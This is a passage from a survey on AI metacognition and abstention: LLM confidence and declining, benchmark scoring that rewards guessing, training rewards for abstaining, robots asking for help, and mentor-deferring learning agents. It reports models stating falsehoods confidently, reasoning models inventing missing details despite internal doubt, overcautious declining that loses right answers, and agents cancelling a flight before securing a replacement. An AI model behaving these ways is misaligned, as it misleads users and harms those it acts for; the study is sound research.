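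The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that was 80% confident should have switched from answering to declining when the threshold passed 80%. The fitted switching points at that confidence were 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's switching point was 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, which reaches zero at a confidence of 54%. So even when told to answer if it was more than 0% sure, GPT-4o would decline about half of the questions on which it was 54% confident.

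The prompt's wording may explain some of this caution. In this phase, answering "5" meant asking for advice from an oracle that the prompt had said knew all the correct answers. Under the payoff rule, free advice that is always right is better than any answer the model is unsure of, whatever threshold the prompt gives.

With the original instruction, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually does.

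In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a penalty for errors instead of a confidence threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points and declining earned 0. Under these rules, the threshold for answering is 9% confidence when the penalty is 0.1 and 99% when it is 100. Yet the models rarely declined, and did so about as often at the low penalty as at the high one. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

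Wang and colleagues then applied the payoff rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models they list. They take this as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The gain is limited evidence for this, because every score was still below zero, and a model that declined everything would have scored zero. The models clearly declined too little, but most of the improvement could have come from declining more questions of any kind.

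*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Five models in its tests, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood by their answers whether they were right or wrong, a pattern the paper calls blanket confidence. The paper describes this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring at all would behave the same way.

### What stated confidence measures

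After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence. They showed it the question and its own answer, and it chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, stated confidence was higher for the right one 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 75% for output-based confidence. A useless measure would score 50%.

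Even so, in all four models, stated confidence and output-based confidence each helped predict whether the model would decline in ways that the other didn't. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline draws on two signals, one from choosing an answer and another from evaluating it afterwards. They describe the second as a sign that models can detect errors using information that their output probabilities don't contain.

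The follow-up casts doubt on that last suggestion. Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. On average, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later decline than of whether its answer was right, by 16 points on the same scale. Output-based confidence predicted both about equally well.

A gap like this can arise simply because a model declines whenever its stated confidence is below some threshold. Stated confidence would then predict declining very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of being right. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output-based confidence could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted declining (64% for the median case) but not correctness (49%). If stated confidence were a rough estimate of correctness with extra information about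 errors, the remainder would have predicted both.

Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to keep its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Consistent with this, a simple classifier that read Gemma 4's internal state just after it answered could distinguish, 94% of the time, answers the model would later decline from those it would keep, but it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only 66% of the time.

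If stated confidence partly measures willingness to commit, we should expect it to predict declining, so the first study's result is not evidence of a second check on the answer. This also matters for anyone who uses a model's stated confidence to decide whether to trust the model. For models that reason before answering, there may be no better measure of uncertainty, because the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text and the probability of the final answer captures little of it.

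### Delegating a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' confidence through their choices instead of asking them about it. In the Delegate Game, a model first saw how a fictitious teammate had done on 50 questions. It could then answer each new question or hand it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible as a team. Errors had no penalty, so a model should delegate whenever its confidence is below the teammate's accuracy.

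Many of the models more often delegated questions that they had got wrong in an earlier test without a teammate, but the link was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the spread of a model's earlier output probabilities in place of whether its earlier answer was right. Newer models generally did better.

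The visible signs often had as much influence as the model's own uncertainty, and they could mislead. Several models delegated questions that asked for a number more often, although they were better than average at those. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5 points on one set of questions and 9 on another.

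Response competition could be a problem here too, because the model could answer or delegate in the same response. Ackerman therefore had some models decide whether to delegate before they could answer, as Hampton had done with monkeys. The link between delegating and uncertainty weakened but did not disappear.

### Whether this is monitoring

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, a model can't track how reliable it is and must always produce some output, and when it writes "I'm not sure", those words are just another likely continuation of the text.

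The experiments contradict part of this. Output-based confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though imperfectly, and the models decline more often when it is low. Although "5" is an output like any other, a monkey's touch on the icon for declining is also a response like any other. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that nobody has shown that these models have a separate mechanism that monitors the rest of the model.

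*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for showing that a language model has an introspective mechanism. First, the model's report must depend on information about its internal state that an outsider couldn't get from the question. This is close to Hampton's requirement that a monkey use private information. Second, the model must have a state that represents something about another of its states, such as "I was guessing". This is close to the metarepresentation that Carruthers finds missing in monkeys. The paper also compares the dispute over language models with the one over animals.

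They argue that some positive results fail even the first condition. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that came with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly the true and false answers each figured in the model's internal state as it reasoned. After seeing some labelled examples, the models could often predict this measure for new questions, which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took as a sign that the models monitor their own beliefs. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the names in each question, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the model's reasoning. The classifier predicted the measure at least as well as the models did, so the models may have been guessing from the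 question.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiments come closer to meeting the first condition, because the models' confidence predicted whether they declined, even after allowing for difficulty and wording. They don't meet the second, because everything a language model does depends on its internal state, so a decision that depends on confidence doesn't have to involve a representation of that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with such a representation but don't establish that one exists. Kiani and Shadlen's experiments leave the same question open for monkeys.

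In practice, the quality of the signal may matter more than whether it counts as metacognition. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that confidence can be well calibrated and still useless for deciding which questions to decline. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

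They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 71% of the time, which is within the range of the models Kumaran and colleagues tested. The model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5% by declining. It would still lose about 28% of its right answers if the 71% rose to 85%, which is about the best that Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions. They therefore suggest that a model in doubt should often give its answer and say that it is unsure.

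## Scoring and training that make declining worthwhile

Most of the monkeys in these experiments got something for opting out, whether a smaller drink, a single pellet or just escape from a time-out. A typical test for language models gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards guessing. They think it helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

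Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that replaces many errors and a few lucky guesses with "I don't know" appears to make the model worse.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

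Scoring is the second half of their explanation. The first half is about how models learn to predict text. Some facts in that text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. If that share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but accuracy scores give developers little reason to do so.

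### Stating the charge for an error

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With this penalty, answering scores better on average than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline and score 0. Under plain accuracy scoring, wrong answers lose nothing, so answering would average 0.6 points and the model should guess.

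Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question, and in doing this in the main tests instead of adding more tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model that declines often will score better than one that rarely declines when the penalty is large, and worse when it is small. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well in both cases by changing how often it declines.

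*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, shows that giving credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. A penalty of L for an error is equivalent to a credit of L/(1 + L) for declining, so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a credit of 0.75. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys could take a sure drink worth 0.8 of the reward for a correct choice, which is equivalent to a penalty of 4.

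They also compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
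| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess works much like a forced trial. When it could decline, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered. If those answers stayed the same when it had to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined. This is good evidence that it declined questions it was likely to get wrong, and accuracy scoring ranked it lower for doing so.

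Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. Under scoring that subtracts 1 for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 how it would be scored, without the check, raised its score to 0.18.

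These models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, unlike the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which declined about as often at every penalty. But these models still didn't decline enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better to decline everything.

### Questions that nobody can answer

SimpleQA's questions all have answers, which a model may or may not know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, or none that the model could give. Some rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, one asks about a dog's dose of medicine without giving the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.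 These questions resemble the trials on which Hampton showed his monkeys no picture, because no amount of knowledge would help.

The results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions to almost zero on another, which required medical judgements. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did hardly better than ones with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where this training is meant to improve performance.

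One of these reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the problem. When the researchers let it reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its rate of abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems internally but don't flag them. In these cases, the models seem to have more trouble acting on doubt than detecting it.

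In a series of models saved at different stages of training, abstention got worse after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which suggests that this stage was a cause. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model the same incentive to guess as an accuracy test does. But the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested are now old. An instruction describing when not to answer also improved their abstention, so the deficit was at least partly a habit.

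### Current scores for errors and abstentions

Newer tests count errors and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, subtracts a model's percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones to get a net score, with no penalty for declining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

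The test's results also include a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. Carbon's rate was 11%. The published figures are enough to estimate how the two models' answers were divided among these categories, and how the same answers would score if the penalty for wrong answers were higher.

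| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Score with a charge of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a charge of 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a charge of 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers; otherwise, Carbon is better. Fable might decline more often if it were told about a larger penalty for wrong answers, so the last two rows, which are based on its current behavior, may understate how well it could score.

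A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

When the test first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise to 54. Some of the rise must come from models knowing more facts, which Yona and colleagues think explains most of the recent progress on such questions. But a model that gets 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong must also be declining selectively.

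Newer models aren't always better at abstaining, even within one family. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. The extra answers were apparently right a little less than half the time. Mythos 5.1 would still score higher on accuracy alone.

### Rewards for declining and for honest confidence

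Training can use the same payoffs as a test. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking is vague because it doesn't set a confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. Changing the −1 to −9 raises the threshold to 90%.

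In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a three-way reward of this kind, and these models gave fewer wrong answers than models rewarded for accuracy alone. But if the sizes of the rewards are poorly chosen, training can teach a model to decline everything. If a model starts out right on 30% of questions, can't yet tell which ones, and loses a point for each error, answering earns −0.4 on average. Its quickest way to improve is to decline every question, and once it stops answering, it gets no more feedback on its answers.

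Another approach has the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewards it for both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 by saying 60%, but only 0.2 by saying 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

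The first term in Damani and colleagues' reward matters because, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes, a model could be perfectly calibrated by always being wrong and always stating 0% confidence. That policy gets zero reward under their method. Damani and colleagues report that the method made stated confidence much better calibrated without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

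Unlike a fixed reward for declining, this approach lets the user choose the threshold after training. With the same model, a hospital could withhold answers below 95% confidence and a quiz player could accept any answer above 30%. The approach would also address the problem Kumaran found, that models' stated confidence reflects how likely they are to keep an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

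Other methods change the training examples or the measure of error. A survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describes one that first trains a model to abstain when it is very uncertain, then restores the general abilities it lost in that training. The need for the second step suggests that abstention training alone can weaken a model's general abilities.

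### Objections to rewarding abstention

The most obvious risk is false abstention, where a model declines questions it would have got right. A penalty changes how often a model declines, but doesn't by itself make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that declined often enough to make errors rare lost about half of its right answers. They estimate that this loss would fall below 5% only if right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones at least 95% of the time, a rate well above any they found for questions that depend on knowledge. A high penalty is still worth using where errors are dangerous, even though some right answers will be lost.

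Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is also difficult, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering, but acknowledge that people using a model rarely do so. A model that declines appropriately when a test states the penalty may still misjudge how harmful a wrong answer to an ordinary question would be.

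A threshold that works in one subject may also fail in another. Suppose a model's answers at a stated confidence of 80% are right 85% of the time in history but 60% of the time in medicine. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, these answers gain an average of 0.4 points each in history and lose 0.6 in medicine, although the same threshold applies to both. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the early stages of training after text prediction also had uneven effects, improving abstention on most kinds of question but worsening it on those with missing details. They suspect that the training examples included too few of these. Developers therefore need to check abstention subject by subject, since a good average can hide a subject in which the model almost never declines.

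Models may also learn to sound unsure without getting better at judging their answers. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every reply, the caveat doesn't help users decide which replies to trust. Tests can encourage such caveats. AbstentionBench counts a reply as abstaining if it doesn't answer directly, which can include expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. Another language model classifies the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

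Earlier training discouraged models from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a program that scores replies during training to imitate human preferences. It gave plain statements an average of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. Reversing those scores could make a model hedge more, but it would not teach the model when to hedge unless the reward also depended on whether each answer was right.

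Even a reward for admitting mistakes may not be enough. Yona and colleagues cite work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess when they had broken rules. The models learned to admit deliberate violations, but this didn't carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues think this is because a model can't report an error if it has no internal sign of having made one.

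## Robots and learning agents that ask a person for help

A robot that opts out of a step still has a job to finish, so it usually opts out by asking for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. The user picks a success rate, and the robot tries to reach it with as few questions as possible.

In KnowNo's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, E, for anything not on the list. The model then chooses a letter, and KnowNo reads the probability the model gives to each letter. Comparing letters works better than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

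### Turning past errors into a threshold

KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on past cases into a guarantee about new ones. With 400 past cases and a target of 85%, the basic method works as follows:

1. A person marks the right option in each of the 400 cases.
2. The system records the probability that the model gave to each right option.
3. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as its threshold.
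4. In a new case, it keeps every option whose probability is at least the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If three options have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first is above the threshold, and the robot acts. If they have 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, two are above it, and the robot asks which one the person wants. But with 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 it would act, although the best option's probability is still 0.55. The payoff rule depends only on confidence in the best option, while KnowNo also depends on how plausible the others are.

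If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the cases are ranked by the probability assigned to their right option. The guarantee follows because the chance that the new case is in the top 341, and so passes the threshold, is 341/401, or just over 85%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that someone might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore aim above the target to be 99% sure of meeting it with the set they have. For a target of 85%, they aim for about 89%.

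A task with several steps counts as one case, and its score is the lowest probability that any of its right options received. If the right options in a three-step task received probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score is 0.4. This makes the guarantee apply to the whole task, even though each step affects the next.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the options left will include the right one in at least 85% of cases. If the person then picks it, the robot has the right plan. But the guarantee only loosely limits how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Suppose the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and always gets the right plan in those. The errors, up to 15% of all cases, could then all fall among the 33% in which it acts alone, so it could be wrong in up to 45% of those.

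Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and on sorting toy food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a limit. They set that limit so both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
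|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets, but the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can do what it plans and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly.

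The robots also needed a lot of help. They need even more when the language model's probabilities are poor, although the guarantee still holds. With GPT-3.5, an older model that was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still reached its planning target in the kitchen, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the old ones. If the robot moves to a home where the owner has her own names for things, the right option might fall below 0.3 in 40% of cases. The robot could then succeed at most 60% of the time, unless it asks for help when no option reaches 0.3 and the owner supplies the answer. The method doesn't detect the change, so the model might give 0.80 to the wrong bowl and the robot would act without asking. Fixing this requires collecting new cases. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 cases for single-step tasks and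 four hours for longer ones.

### Fewer questions, and robots without a list of options

Several later methods keep conformal prediction but improve the probabilities that go into it. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) have the model reason about what is uncertain in an instruction before it chooses, and report fewer unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model to leave fewer options above the threshold, which also reduces requests for help.

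*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates the question of what the person wants from the question of whether the robot's planned actions would achieve it. A single probability combines the two. If someone asks the robot to put a block in "the hole" when there are two, the model first estimates how likely they are to mean the left or the right one. It can then account for the fact that all the planned actions would put the block in the right hole. If the person meant the left, asking them to choose among those actions would be useless.

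Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a list of options to narrow down. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks how uncertain such a model is over a sequence of outputs and uses this to learn when to ask for help. It found conformal prediction useful mainly as a point of comparison, and concluded that these models need methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

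Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep a statistical guarantee but apply it to complete tasks. They train a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is above a threshold. They test candidate thresholds on whole tasks, discard any that might allow too many failures, and keep the one that leads to the fewest requests.

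For example, suppose the limit is 20% failures and the researchers try five thresholds with 100 runs each. To keep the overall chance of approving a bad threshold below 5%, each one has to pass a test at the 1% level. A threshold with ten failures passes, because a robot that failed 20% of the time would fail ten or fewer times in 100 runs with a probability of only 0.6%. With eleven failures, the corresponding probability is 1.3%, so the threshold does not pass.

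They tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks and met the target in 11 of the 12 combinations. With one model, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% when the expert made 49% of the decisions. When the robot asked equally often but at random, success was 65.5%. Choosing when to ask therefore added 6.5 points, whereas the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* did not clearly do better than a fixed schedule.

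On the longest tasks, the same robot succeeded only 43% of the time, against a target of 40%, even though the expert made two thirds of the decisions. The expert was also a trained program that could fail, and the limit Liu and colleagues prove on the robot's failures starts from the expert's failure rate.

Their robot also stores the expert's corrections and consults them later. Over several rounds it succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each round of corrections changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee based on the old threshold may no longer hold, even if nothing around the robot changes. The researchers therefore use fresh tasks to choose a new threshold each time.

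### Learning when an error can't be undone

These methods start with a trained robot and a record of past cases. A learning agent may have neither, and learning by trial and error is dangerous if some errors are irreversible. Theorists have therefore studied agents that can ask a mentor to show what he or she would do in the current situation.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as an irreparable error. An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps therefore has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A low average error rate is not enough, and the total added risk has to shrink towards zero.

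They first prove that any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe on them. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets which action is safe in each one independently. The agent can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over many steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

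The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations, so that using it in a slightly different one adds only a slight risk. The agent then follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help when the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its guess. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, both the added risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

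An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to earning reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. Some earlier work compared an agent only with the best it could do from wherever it had ended up, so an agent that had ruined its prospects could still count as a success.

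The number of questions in this result grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), ignoring other factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, that comes to about 3% of steps for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but in a complicated world this could take too long to be useful. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with existing data so it doesn't have to learn everything from the mentor. Their proof also requires the agent to measure perfectly how familiar a situation is, which nobody knows how to do in general.

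### Agents that expect the worst

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers many models of how the world might work, instead of using a measure of similarity, and updates the probability of each model as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

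Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, so the agent keeps the first three. A bold plan would earn 0.9 under the first two but 0.1 under the third, while a cautious plan would earn at least 0.5 under all three. The agent chooses the cautious plan, even though the bold one earns more on average. If the agent had to cover only 85% of the probability, it would drop the third model and choose the bold plan.

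This agent would rarely explore on its own, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor. To decide when, it randomly picks one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get under those models. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This second result covers a broad class of events, and designers don't have to list the ones they fear. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. Running the agent exactly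 would take an impractical amount of computing.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. Real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. It hands over control whenever the reward it expects falls to −1 or below. For example, if L is 999 and the agent otherwise expects the full reward of 1, it hands over control when it sees a 0.2% chance of losing 999 at every later step. The agent sees a higher chance of that loss when it faces something unprecedented, because it can't rule out disaster from experience.

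They prove that the agent defers to a mentor for safety only a limited number of times on average, however long it runs. It also lets the mentor take over at random so that it can learn. These periods become rarer but longer, and the share of time they take up falls to zero very slowly. With the schedule in their proof, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead would still have a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and 26% around the billionth.

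The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid a useful result that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor. Like the other agents here, it also needs a mentor. Plaut studies an agent that has none. It abstains in unfamiliar situations and starts with a policy that works in familiar ones, but its guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated.

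### Slow, mistaken and tired helpers

The parents in Goupil and colleagues' experiment always knew where the toy was, but a robot's helper may be wrong or busy. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. They watched its progress on a map, decided whether each alert needed a response and guided the robot out of trouble. They also had to check the labels it gave to objects in its photographs, and every alert took attention away from that work.

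The payoff rule can include these costs. Suppose the helper is right with probability q, and asking costs k in time and annoyance. With a reward of r for a right choice and a cost of c for an error, the robot should ask only if its own confidence is below

q − k / (r + c)

Suppose a robot gains r = 1 for a right action, loses c = 3 for a wrong one and loses k = 0.2 each time it asks for help. It should ask a perfect helper whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the helper is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 85%. If the helper is tired, is right only 80% of the time and minds each interruption twice as much (k = 0.4), the threshold falls to 70%. A slow answer also raises k, and an answer that arrives after the robot has had to act is useless.

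KnowNo does not make this adjustment, because it assumes the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person gets 10% of the answers wrong, a guaranteed success rate of 85% falls to about 78%.

Asking for help more often can then make the robot less reliable. Suppose a user raises the target success rate from 85% to 95%, which increases requests from 67% of cases to 90%, and the extra work raises the helper's error rate from 2% to 15%. The success rate that the user can count on falls from about 84% to 81.5%.

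The theoretical guarantees have the same weakness. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor whose policy stays the same however often the agent asks. That assumption fails for a person whose answers get worse with every interruption, and the agent asks most often at the beginning, when it most needs the answers.

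## Software agents that should stop partway through a task

A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to search files, send messages or make payments. A model that answers a single question has the whole question from the start and can decline without leaving anything half done. In a long task, the reason to stop may appear only after several steps, when the agent may already have made a change it can't undo.

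*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a user's flight and book another. Some cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and left the user with no flight. Suppose there is an 80% chance of finding a suitable seat, and that rebooking is worth 1, keeping the old flight 0 and having no flight −4. Cancelling first is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, while checking for a seat first, and stopping if there is none, is worth 0.8. The agent is equally confident of finding a seat in both cases, but checking first lets it stop while the user still has the old flight.

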